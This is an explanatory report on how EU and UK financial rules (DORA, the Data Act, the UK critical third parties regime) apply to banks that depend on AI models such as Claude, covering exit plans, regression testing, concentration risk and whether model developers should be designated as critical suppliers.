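In this invented example, a bank that lends to small businesses buys Claude through AWS's Bedrock service. The bank receives 300 applications each working day. Claude reads each applicant's accounts and contracts and drafts a credit assessment, which a loan officer approves or changes.

A rented model fits DORA's definition of an ICT (information and communication technology) service. The law firm Osborne Clarke's annotated copy of DORA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), gives that definition as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" on an ongoing basis. The European Banking Authority published guidelines on suppliers in September 2026, but these cover non-ICT services, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026).

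DORA's strictest duties apply only when a service supports a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if its disruption would materially harm the firm's finances or the continuity of its services, or if performing it badly would materially impair the firm's compliance with its licence conditions or financial law.

Lending is an important function for a bank, but a tool may contribute very little to it. In the first months of using Claude, the bank's officers still read every document and use Claude's draft only as a second opinion. If Claude stopped, they would still decide all 300 applications a day, and the bank could reasonably argue that the strictest duties don't apply. A year later, most of the officers have moved to other work and the rest can assess only 100 applications a day by hand, so losing Claude would leave two-thirds of applicants waiting.

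The bank may not have signed a new contract in that year, so it can't rely on its purchasing process to detect the change. It has to review the tool as staff come to depend on it, and tell its supervisor promptly when a function becomes critical. Even without an outage, the bank might break the rules on sound lending if Claude began to overlook existing debts.

### Where Anthropic appears in the register

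Article 28 of DORA (official text on EUR-Lex) requires firms to keep a register of all their contracts for ICT services and to mark those that support critical or important functions. The loan bank's contract is with AWS, so the register lists AWS as the direct provider. The EU's standard template gives a direct provider rank 1 and its subcontractors rank 2, 3 and so on. Firms have to include the subcontractors on which a critical service really depends.

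It is less obvious whether Anthropic is one of them. Because only AWS processes the bank's data on Bedrock, the bank could argue that Anthropic licenses a product to AWS and provides no continuing service. But when Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, AWS revoked access the same evening. It is safer for the bank to include Anthropic in its register, which would otherwise omit a company that could stop its lending.

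| How the bank gets Claude | Direct provider | Others in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Anthropic, which supplies the model |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS or Anthropic, depending on the contract | The other of the two |
| Another company's loan software | The software company | Anthropic, and AWS if it hosts the model |

### Concentration risk and contract terms

Article 29 requires a firm to assess concentration risk before it signs a contract for a critical function. The firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the firm would have several such contracts with the same supplier or with "closely connected" ones. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

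If the bank already keeps its customer database on AWS and adds Claude through Bedrock, one failure at AWS could stop both. Buying Claude directly from Anthropic would reduce this overlap, but the bank would have another supplier to review. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so a supervisor might treat the two companies as closely connected, which could make the gain smaller than it looks. Using a different developer's model on Bedrock would protect the bank against losing Anthropic but not against losing AWS.

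The bank must also consider what happens if a supplier goes bankrupt, how it would recover its data urgently, and whether it could enforce EU data-protection rules against a company in the United States. Long chains of subcontractors need particular attention because they can make a service hard to monitor. But DORA sets no maximum for how much a firm may buy from one supplier, so the bank may put everything on AWS if it can justify the decision. A recital against "strict caps and limits" appears in Springlex (2022), an unofficial copy of the law.

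The contract must let the bank leave in four situations:

- The supplier seriously breaches the law or the contract.
- Monitoring reveals a change that could affect the service.
- The supplier proves weak at managing technology risk, especially in protecting data.
- The arrangement stops the supervisor from supervising the bank effectively.

Retiring the Claude version that the bank tested might count as a change that affects the service. These rights help a bank that wants to leave its supplier, but not one whose supplier stops providing the service first. To cover that case, Article 30 requires contracts for critical functions to include a "mandatory adequate transition period", in which the supplier keeps providing the service until the bank has had time to move. The period must be long enough for the complexity of the service. Every ICT contract must also provide for the return of the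 firm's data in an accessible format.

Providers' standard terms offer less than this, so the bank has to negotiate. That can be difficult because, according to Recital 28 of DORA (reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*), suppliers often sell standardised services and firms struggle to get terms adapted to financial rules. A large bank may manage it, but a small one that accepts a host's online terms could have no transition period.

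In this example, the transition clause binds AWS, which can supply Claude only while Anthropic and the law allow it to. A good clause would help if AWS decided to drop the bank as a customer, but it could not have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026. The bank therefore needs an exit plan that works without its suppliers' cooperation.

### What a credible exit test contains

Article 28 requires a firm to have an exit plan that lets it leave a supplier without disrupting its business, falling short of its regulatory duties or harming "the continuity and quality of services provided to clients". The plan must allow for a decline in quality as well as the supplier's failure, so it should cover a model that gradually gets worse at reading accounts, even if the model never goes down. The firm must also identify alternatives, which can include doing the work in-house, and plan how to move its data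 to them.

Plans must also be "sufficiently tested". DORA doesn't define this, beyond allowing for a firm's size, risks and complexity. Vendors have responded with templates. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) provides a separate plan for each critical arrangement and a log of each test's scenario, findings, repairs and follow-up test. It organises the paperwork sensibly, but a bank could complete it after a meeting, without switching anything off, and so without learning how long an exit takes or how good the replacement is.

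The loan bank should first work out how long it has to replace the model. Its officers can assess 100 applications a day by hand, or 400 with a replacement model. Under the formula from the insurer's case, decisions would run late for three times as long as the bank is without a model. If managers will tolerate 15 working days of late decisions, the replacement must be approved and working within five.

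| Part of the test | What staff do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Block Claude by every route in a copy of the lending system | Nothing fails that was missing from the bank's list |
| Manual work | Assess applications for a day without AI | 100 finished |
| Records | Restore prompts, test cases and past assessments | The bank needs nothing from AWS or Anthropic |
| Quality | Run 1,000 old applications on the backup model | Errors stay below a limit set beforehand |
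| Capacity | Send the backup a day's applications and part of a backlog | 400 finished within the account's usage limits |
| Approval | Credit, security and data-protection staff review the results | Signed within five working days of the cut-off |

Quality is the hardest of these to test. The bank knows which borrowers repaid, but it can't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A test that used only past borrowers would therefore miss a model that wrongly refuses good businesses. Experienced officers should assess a sample that includes refused applications, without seeing either model's answer.

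A new model can also change the bank's lending without making any clear mistakes. Suppose Claude recommends approving 60% of applications and the backup 63%. That is nine more loans a day, or about 2,250 over 250 working days. Each may be defensible, but together they would make the bank's lending riskier than its managers had agreed. The credit managers might want to tighten the instructions before the backup goes live, so it is much better to discover the difference in a test than in the five days after a cut-off.

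A full test like this might take a small team several weeks. The bank could run one every year or two, with a quicker check whenever it changes its prompts or backup. That seems proportionate for a system on which two-thirds of its lending depends, but would be excessive for a chatbot that helps staff look up the holiday policy.

### How the EU chooses critical suppliers

DORA also places the most important suppliers, called critical ICT third-party providers (CTPPs), under direct EU oversight. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, choose them under Article 31. The authorities consider how badly a large failure of the supplier would affect financial services, how many systemically important institutions rely on it, and how far firms' critical functions depend on it. They include dependence through subcontractors as well as through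 direct contracts.

The authorities also have to judge the supplier's substitutability, meaning how easily firms could replace it. They consider whether real alternatives exist, even partial ones, given the number of competitors, market shares and any proprietary technology. They also consider how hard it would be to move data and work to an alternative, because of the cost, time or risks of the move.

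ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the first round worked. The authorities collected firms' registers, assessed the suppliers with national supervisors, and notified those they considered critical. DORA gives a notified supplier six weeks to respond. On 18 November 2025 the authorities published a list of 19 companies, most of which PwC Legal names by their full legal titles. They fall roughly into five groups:

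| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing | AWS, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data and business software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk, SAP |

The list includes no independent model developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or France's Mistral. Some designated groups, including Google and Amazon, do develop models, and DORA requires the authorities to consider a group's services as a whole. Google's Gemini is therefore closer to EU oversight than Claude, though Google was probably designated for its cloud business.

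The authorities must update the list every year, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025). They do not appear to have published a 2026 list by early December. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the UK, which has its own regime, reached nine designations in November.

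Anthropic or OpenAI could plausibly qualify in a later round, but the evidence on substitutability is mixed. Several developers sell models that can read a set of accounts, so a bank has alternatives. However, most companies in the VentureBeat survey that had replaced a model needed weeks of extra engineering, which suggests that migration is difficult. The authorities would also need to know how many firms depend on each developer. If 100 banks use Claude through a cloud host and record only the host, the registers will show heavy dependence on AWS or Google and none on Anthropic.

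### How far oversight of a host reaches

Each CTPP has a lead overseer, one of the three European authorities. PwC Legal writes that the authorities can issue recommendations, inspect a CTPP, require it to fix problems and, if necessary, use coercive measures. Morgan Lewis suggests that the authorities could also supervise subcontractors more closely by assessing how a CTPP manages them.

In the loan bank's case, AWS's overseer could examine how AWS would handle the loss of Claude, including how much warning it gives customers, whether it has enough capacity for them to move to other models, and what terms apply if AWS or Anthropic wants to end their agreement. Under DORA, an overseer can also recommend that a CTPP not enter into certain subcontracts with companies outside the EU if these would seriously threaten financial stability.

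This oversight covers the company that hosts the model. Overseeing AWS doesn't give the overseer authority over Anthropic, so it can't require Anthropic to keep an old model available or explain a change in Claude's answers. Inspecting Amazon's data centres also wouldn't show whether Claude assesses loans well, which the bank remains responsible for checking.

Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control could be limited even over the cloud hosts, although the list includes some EU subsidiaries. For example, the authorities designated Microsoft Ireland Operations, but its US parent makes many of the important decisions. A US export order would bind the parent regardless of what the EU's overseers recommended to the subsidiary.

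Under DORA, national supervisors can also, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend or end their use of a CTPP's service if the CTPP doesn't deal with the risks its overseer has identified. The CTPP must then cooperate with the firms that have to leave. Supervisors have to give firms time to carry out their exit plans, so such a stressed exit should come with more warning than the suspension of Fable 5 did.

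### Switching under the Data Act

The Data Act's rules on switching have applied since September 2025. They cover services that give customers on-demand access to shared computing resources, wherever the provider is based, as long as it offers them to customers in the EU. DLA Piper's *Cloud exit under the EU Data Act* (2026) sets out the timetable that a contract has to follow:

| Stage | Limit |
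|---|---|
| Customer's notice that it wants to switch | At most 2 months |
| Transition to the new service | Normally at most 30 days |
| Transition if 30 days is technically unfeasible | At most 7 months, and the provider must explain why within 14 working days |
| Time to retrieve data after the transition | At least 30 days |

A normal switch should therefore take no more than about three months, and a technically difficult one up to nine. The customer can extend the transition once. During the transition, the provider must keep the service running, give reasonable help and warn of known risks to continuity. Afterwards it must delete the customer's data.

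Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge only their direct costs for a switch. From that date, they may not charge for switching at all, including for transferring data out. They may still charge ordinary usage fees, and DLA Piper warns that charges for ending a contract early may raise separate questions. The loan bank might therefore still owe AWS any spending it had committed to.

A provider can still charge for switching if it built most of a service's main features for one customer and doesn't sell the service widely. The switching rules don't apply to temporary versions for testing, which could include some preview models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed further exemptions as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. These would cover contracts signed by 12 September 2025 for services adapted to a customer's needs or sold by small and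 medium-sized providers. They would make little difference to a bank that uses a standard model from AWS. The package would also change DORA, mainly its rules on incident reporting, but not its duties on exit plans.

The Data Act probably covers access to a model through Bedrock or a developer's own API, because its rules include finished software as well as raw computing power. This isn't certain, since a provider might argue that its customers buy answers and never control the computers that produce them. A bank that moved from Claude to another model on Bedrock would have little use for the Act's switching rights, because Amazon would still be its provider.

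The more important limit is on what the customer can take away. The bank can export its prompts, uploaded documents, settings and past results, but not Claude itself, because the model's weights are Anthropic's trade secret. DLA Piper explains that providers may not use trade secrets to obstruct a switch, but that the line between a customer's data and a provider's know-how is rarely obvious. A fine-tuned model, for example, is hard to classify because the bank's loan files helped shape it, but the tuning would be useless without Claude.

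The Data Act goes further for basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, where a provider must take reasonable measures to help the customer get comparable results from the new service. Providers of platforms and software must mainly offer open interfaces and make data portable. A model service looks more like a platform than a server, so the bank has a right to move its loan files but isn't entitled to comparable loan assessments from a new provider.

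Much of a model's behaviour isn't in the customer's data. Suppose the bank's prompt tells the model to flag applicants whose debts are "high" for their income. Claude might flag most applicants whose repayments take more than 40% of their income, while another model does so only above 50%. The exported prompt contains the same word either way. Only a regression test against the bank's past results would reveal the difference, so those results are among the most useful things to export. The bank should export them regularly rather than wait for the 30 days after a switch.

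The Data Act is also designed for a customer that has decided to leave and a provider that can keep serving it in the meantime. Neither condition holds when a government stops a model overnight. The Act therefore makes planned exits cheaper and better organised, but helps much less with stressed exits.

### What the ECB and the ESRB found

Failures at suppliers are common in finance. The first annual report under DORA attributed about a third of firms' ICT failures to third parties (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). The European Central Bank (ECB) said around one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with outside suppliers (EconoTimes, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*, 2026). The two figures measure different things, and neither is specific to AI.

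The ECB addressed shared AI providers on 18 November 2026 in Weistroffer's study *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) summarises the study's argument that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI to score borrowers, detect fraud and manage investments, and that those relying on the same few model and cloud companies share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. An outage could stop one bank's lending and another's fraud checks at the same time, although neither bank would see the connection in its own records.

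The study drew on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and recent research. About 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, some 6.5 percentage points more than a year earlier. Anthropic's data on its Claude.ai service suggested that people were also delegating more. The share of task-oriented conversations in which they left the work to Claude rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025. These figures make growing dependence plausible, but they don't measure how many banks would have to stop lending if one developer failed. The study warned that different surveys are not directly comparable, and called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

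In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" increases operational risk for companies and public authorities.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system, published its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) on 7 July. The warning, dated 25 June, is mainly about cyberattacks rather than supplier failure. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) summarises the evidence that the newest models can find software vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out full attacks on their own. The ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain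 cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) quotes the ESRB as saying that the concentration of leading AI companies outside the EU creates "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks". The board called for the EU to build up its own capacity and expertise.

The ESRB expects powerful models to strengthen defences eventually, but to give attackers an advantage first. European banks need these models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do, but the US government showed in June that it could remove access in an evening. An exit plan can't fully solve this problem if every comparable model comes from the same country. A European or downloadable model would be harder to cut off, but it might miss vulnerabilities that the best American models would find.

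### The dispute over mandatory portability

Portability is the ability to move applications and data from one supplier to another with little change. The financial industry accepts that portability is useful but objects to being required to provide it. *Public Cloud Portability* (2025), a white paper from the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a trade body, argues against such a requirement. The paper covers cloud services in general, so its arguments apply better to some parts of an AI system than to others.

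The GFMA argues that moving to another provider takes too long to help in an outage. A bank may need to restore a service within hours, while moving specialised applications can take months of configuring, testing and rewriting. The GFMA therefore separates recovery from exit planning, and suggests backups, other regions of the same cloud and manual procedures for recovery. The distinction is fair, but it is a weak objection to exit plans, which are for cases where the original service isn't coming back.

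Another objection is that running an application on two clouds at once would, according to the GFMA, probably double the cost of building it. It would also give attackers more targets and staff more systems to keep up to date. The supplier of software that hides the differences between clouds can itself become hard to leave. If every supplier had to offer interchangeable services, customers might get only the features that all of them share.

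These objections are weaker for model access than for a bank's whole computer system. The loan bank's prompts are small, it can keep its loan files on its own systems, and a gateway can send requests to a second model without duplicating the rest of the bank's system. Testing and approving the second model is still expensive, and the security concern remains because a second company would receive applicants' financial records. The GFMA represents firms that would have to pay for portability, so it has a reason to stress the costs, but most of the problems it describes are real.

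EU law already accommodates some of the industry's concerns. DORA doesn't require a bank to use two clouds or run two models side by side, and it adjusts the amount of testing to a firm's size and risks. The Data Act puts much of the technical burden on suppliers. But regulators don't accept difficulty as a reason not to prepare. Under DORA, a firm remains "fully responsible" for its obligations when it uses a supplier. According to DLA Piper, lock-in, exit planning and regular testing of exit plans are core concerns in the ECB's guide to cloud outsourcing.

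The GFMA's best argument is that capacity could run short if many firms left a supplier at once, as it could after a large AI outage. Customers can't reserve capacity in advance with most cloud services, though they can with some AI services, and building their own data centres would take years.

An exit test at a single bank can't detect this problem. Suppose ten banks like the one in the example all name the same backup model, which can handle another 1,500 applications a day. Each bank sends its 400 applications on a different day and passes. If all ten lost Claude on the same morning, they would send 4,000. Only someone who could see all ten plans would notice the shortage. Article 49 of DORA lets the European authorities organise joint crisis exercises across the financial sector. It mentions cyberattacks in particular, but the exercises can also test how far finance depends on other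 industries.

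## The UK regime for critical third parties

DORA does not cover financial firms in the UK, which made its own rules after leaving the EU. A 2023 law lets the finance ministry, HM Treasury, designate a supplier as a critical third party (CTP) if its failure could harm the whole financial system. Three regulators then oversee the supplier together: the Bank of England; the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers; and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers.

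By early December 2026 the Treasury had designated nine critical third parties, including cloud companies through which banks can get AI models. It had not designated Anthropic, OpenAI or any other independent model developer. A UK bank that wants to be able to stop using one of these developers has to rely on its own preparations, which separate rules already require.

### From recommendation to designation

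The process normally begins when the regulators recommend a supplier for designation, although the Treasury can act without a recommendation. If the Treasury sees merit in the case, it writes to the supplier and usually gives it three months to respond in writing. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the Treasury should make a final decision within about six months of the recommendation. It designates a supplier through regulations, which neither House of Parliament debates or approves.

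Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It must consider how far essential activities depend on those services, and the number and type of firms that use them. A threat to confidence alone is enough. For example, if a dozen banks used the same company to show customers their balances, its failure might cause panic even though every bank still had its money.

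DORA also requires the EU authorities to consider how easily firms could replace a supplier, but the UK test does not mention substitutes. A model developer with several good rivals could therefore meet the UK test if its customers needed weeks to switch to one of them. Substitutes will probably count in practice, and Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* names them as a likely influence on future designations. The law firm also points out that the UK can designate any kind of supplier, while DORA covers only technology companies.

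### What a CTP must do

Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* lists six broad rules of conduct. A critical third party must act with integrity, act with skill and care, act prudently, manage its risks effectively, organise its affairs responsibly, and be open with the regulators. The duty to be open applies to everything the company sells, while the other rules apply mainly to its "systemic third party services", whose failure could threaten the financial system.

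More detailed rules cover technology, cyberattacks and the CTP's own suppliers. A CTP must report serious incidents to the regulators and keep affected firms informed. It must also test how its systemic services would cope with severe but plausible disruption. A test might assume that a cloud region fails, as the Northern Virginia region did in October 2025, and measure how long UK customers would be without service. Every year the CTP gives the regulators a written self-assessment of how well it meets the rules.

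CTPs also need plans for helping customers end their contracts and recover their data. Most customers of AI developers cannot expect this help, since the standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI do not include it.

The regulators can demand information from a CTP and inspect it. According to Claims Journal (2024), they can also ask for a "section 166" report, a type of review they already use for financial firms. A CTP that breaks the rules may receive a public censure or conditions on its services. The regulators can also stop it from signing new contracts with financial firms, or from serving them at all. Morrison Foerster's list of penalties does not include fines.

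A complete ban would be very hard to use. If the regulators barred AWS from serving UK banks, every bank that depended on it would face a stressed exit at the same time, which is what the regime is meant to prevent. A ban on new contracts is a more credible threat, because the CTP would lose business but its existing customers would not be cut off.

### The nine companies

The CTP rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no company for 18 months, because they bind a company only after the Treasury designates it. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. Wraight reports that the Treasury named five more companies on 17 November. The table compares both rounds with the EU's list of critical suppliers from November 2025.

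| Announced | Company | Main business with financial firms | Group also on the EU's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | Cloud | Yes |
| 10 July | Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Cloud | Yes |
| 10 July | Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Cloud | Yes |
| 10 July | Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Cloud | Yes |
| 17 November | BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | Investment-management software | No |
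| 17 November | Bloomberg L.P. | Financial data | Yes |
| 17 November | Bottomline Technologies Limited | Payments software | No |
| 17 November | Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Processing trades and investor communications | No |
| 17 November | Form3 UK Limited | Payments processing | No |

Amazon and Google also develop AI models, Nova and Gemini, but the designations do not automatically bring these models under oversight. The Treasury designates a company and then tells it by letter which of its services are important enough to be overseen. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* describes the four companies designated in July as cloud providers and does not list the services, so it is not publicly known whether Gemini or Amazon Bedrock is among them.

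According to HSF Kramer, the Treasury told MPs that it had chosen the largest cloud providers to UK finance. This suggests that cloud storage and computing mattered most in its choice. If hundreds of banks kept their payment records on AWS but used Nova only to summarise staff surveys, only the storage would count as systemic.

The regulators review the list of services periodically, so it can change. If banks began to use Gemini to approve payments, the regulators could extend their oversight to it without a new designation, since Google Cloud is already a CTP. Anthropic would first have to go through the six-month process. Being American would not exempt it, because the Treasury designated BlackRock's and Bloomberg's US companies in November.

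### The Treasury Committee's deadline

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, had asked for more. Its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, called on the Treasury to designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year. The MPs could not see why the Treasury had been so slow to use its powers. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*, they also wanted the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, to push the Treasury if necessary.

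MPs also accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She accepted that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier whose failure would endanger financial stability. But she wrote that financial firms did not appear to have adopted generative AI or agents in a way that posed a systemic risk. She expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", as firms used more advanced AI.

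The Treasury's reply was less definite about AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that officials were gathering evidence for possible designations. The Treasury expected to make its first decisions by the end of the year but did not promise that they would include an AI company. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, told Computer Weekly that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury".

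Hillier welcomed the July designations and softened her request, saying there "may come a time" when the government needed to consider designating specific AI firms. A few days later, the Treasury published an AI adoption plan for finance. Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) lists a faster CTP programme, including an assessment of key AI and cloud providers, among the plan's recommendations.

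The Treasury had therefore met the cloud part of the committee's request by July. With less than four weeks left in 2026, it had neither designated an independent model developer nor publicly proposed to. It may still be considering one, since it approaches suppliers privately and announces only the result. But if the regulators recommended a developer in December, the Treasury would probably not decide until about June 2027.

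The regulators are also preparing to designate more CTPs. They want CTPs to pay for their own oversight, and in November they asked for views on how to set the fees. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that they also requested income data from companies that think they are likely to be designated. An AI developer would have to decide whether to describe itself as likely to be designated before the deadline of 19 January 2027.

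### How much UK finance buys from AI suppliers

The Bank of England and the FCA survey financial firms about AI every two years. The fourth survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Its best-known result is that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that matter most to firms. The figures in the table are from Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

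| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside suppliers' share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Outside suppliers' share of high-materiality AI systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality systems as a share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |

In 2024 firms were about as likely to buy high-materiality AI systems from outside suppliers as other AI systems, but by 2026 they were much more likely to buy the high-materiality ones. High-materiality systems had become a smaller share of the total, but only because firms reported so many more systems. The number of high-materiality systems rose, and so did the share bought from outside suppliers, so the number bought must have grown by more than half.

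However, only about 100 regulated firms completed the questionnaire, and they supplied the data themselves, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times report. The percentages also count AI systems, not firms. The ten firms with the most systems had 43% of them, while almost half of all firms had ten or fewer. The 53% may therefore mostly describe what a few large companies buy.

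The 53% figure also doesn't measure dependence on foundation model providers. A third-party system could be a fraud detector that a specialist company built years ago without a language model. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models made up only 17% of all AI uses. Their share has probably risen since, but the 53% would still include many systems unrelated to Claude or ChatGPT.

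Supplier concentration is clearest in cloud computing, where three companies accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported in 2026. The most recent comparison for models is from 2024, when CMS's *BoE/FCA* put the top three at 44% of reported model providers and 73% of cloud providers. Banks had a wider choice of model providers than of cloud providers. But a count of relationships treats a small trial the same as a system that checks every payment, so it can understate how much important work depends on one supplier.

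Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, against 77% for those they build, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Assurances can cover a supplier's spare capacity and security, but they can't replace a regression test, which a bank can run without knowing how the model works inside.

About 40% of firms rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years. These figures show that firms worry about losing a supplier, but not how many could replace one. To find that out, the next survey would need to include questions on when each firm last tested an exit from its main AI supplier and how long the replacement took.

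### UK firms' own duty to prepare

A CTP's duties make its services less likely to fail, but a bank is still responsible for what happens if one does. The Treasury told MPs that designation "does not diminish the responsibilities of regulated firms", and HSF Kramer notes that these responsibilities include contingency planning.

Two sets of rules govern a bank's ability to leave a supplier. Under the operational-resilience rules, a bank identifies the services that matter most to customers and the financial system, such as making payments, and sets an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption it can accept. Since the end of March 2025, the rules have required banks, insurers and some other firms to be able to stay within these limits during severe but plausible disruption. A bank can't excuse a breach by blaming its supplier.

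Under the PRA's outsourcing policy, a bank should have a written exit plan for every important outsourced service. The plan should cover both an orderly exit and a stressed one, and the bank should test it as far as possible. The bank can choose whether to move to another supplier, bring the work in-house or find some other way to keep its important services running.

An invented example shows how an impact tolerance becomes a deadline for replacing a model. A bank's software stops 4,000 suspicious payments each working day. Claude summarises the evidence for each, and analysts decide whether to release the money. Without Claude, the analysts can check only 1,500 a day, starting with the oldest. Under the bank's impact tolerance, no payment may wait more than two working days.

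Suppose the bank is without a model for *T* working days. In that time its analysts check 1,500 × *T* payments, which arrived during the first 1,500 / 4,000 of the gap. The next payment in the queue has then been waiting for

*T* × (1 − 1,500 / 4,000) = 0.625 × *T* working days.

This is the longest wait, provided that the replacement can handle at least 4,000 payments a day. To keep the wait below two days, the bank must have the replacement working within 3.2 days. A four-week security review would not fit in that time, so the bank has to approve a second model in advance. If it allowed ten days instead, it would need more than twice as many analysts as it has, enough to check 3,200 payments a day by hand.

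AWS's designation would help this bank in some situations and hardly at all in others. The table assumes that the bank gets Claude through Bedrock and that the regulators count Bedrock as a systemic service.

| Event | What AWS's duties as a CTP add | What the bank still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A fault stops AWS's computers | Testing that should make faults rarer and shorter | A way to check payments until service returns |
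| AWS ends the bank's contract | Help with leaving and recovering data | An approved replacement on another host |
| The US government stops Claude | Prompt information from AWS | An approved model from another developer |
| A new Claude version misses more fraud | Little | A regression test and a different model to fall back on |

### Whether to designate model developers

Designating a model provider would give the regulators information they may not get from a cloud host. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft could all pass their own resilience tests and still lose the same model on the same evening, as happened with Fable 5. If the Treasury designated Anthropic, the company would have to manage the risks from its own suppliers, including those that rent computers to it, and test what would happen if one failed. It would also need a plan for helping UK banks to stop using its services.

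Neither duty would have kept Fable 5 running, because a UK regulator cannot override a US export order. Designation would be more useful when the developer can choose how long to keep a model available. If several large banks needed 90 days to replace a retiring model in their payment systems, the regulators could press Anthropic to extend its 60-day minimum notice for all of them.

The main argument against designation is that the financial system may not yet depend on any developer enough to meet the legal test. Breeden's letter supports this view. The 2026 survey also found that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. If people still make the decisions, they may be able to carry on when a model becomes unavailable.

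However, an AI system's autonomy is a poor guide to how much a firm depends on it. In the payments example, people approve every release, but the bank would exceed its limit within days of losing AI because it no longer has enough analysts to work without it. A better measure would be the number of firms that would breach an impact tolerance if a particular developer's models were unavailable for a week. The regulators would need to ask firms for this information, since it depends on staffing and backups as well as on how the models work.

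The law may also be hard to apply to model developers. The Treasury can designate only a company that "provides services to" financial firms. Anthropic clearly provides a service to a bank that buys Claude directly. If the bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic could argue that its customer is AWS. The Treasury might answer that the bank depends on Anthropic either way, but nobody will know how it treats sales through a host until it designates a developer.

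A more ordinary objection is cost. When the regulators consulted on the CTP rules, suppliers wanted to limit the expense of complying, while financial firms wanted more information and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably afford the fees. But a developer that earned little from UK finance might stop serving banks rather than pay, which would leave the banks with fewer alternatives in an emergency. The trade body techUK argues that UK finance needs control and choice more than it needs to own its technology. Its members sell technology, so it has a commercial interest in that position, but it is right that a bank with only one available supplier can't leave that supplier.

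Banks might also trust a designated developer too much. The Treasury says designation implies no judgement about the quality, security or reliability of a supplier's services. A busy purchasing team could still treat it as an endorsement, especially as most firms already rely on suppliers' assurances. The regulators could reduce this risk by continuing to ask banks for the results of their own exit tests.

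US bank regulators have no public list of critical suppliers like the UK's. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them examine certain work that an outside company does for a bank, much as if the bank had done it itself, without first showing that the company threatens the whole financial system. It is less clear whether the Act covers a general-purpose AI model. In June 2023, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued guidance advising banks to plan how they would end a supplier relationship, whether by moving the work, bringing it in-house or stopping it. The guidance does not have the force of law. Suppliers examined under the Act have no general duty like a CTP's to plan for their customers' departure.

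The UK has a stronger case for assessing the largest developers now than for designating them immediately. There is little public evidence that the failure of one developer would threaten the financial system today. But regulators expect dependence to grow quickly, and if they wait until it is obvious, the Treasury will still need about six months to act. Assessing developers now would shorten that delay and might show that some do not need oversight.

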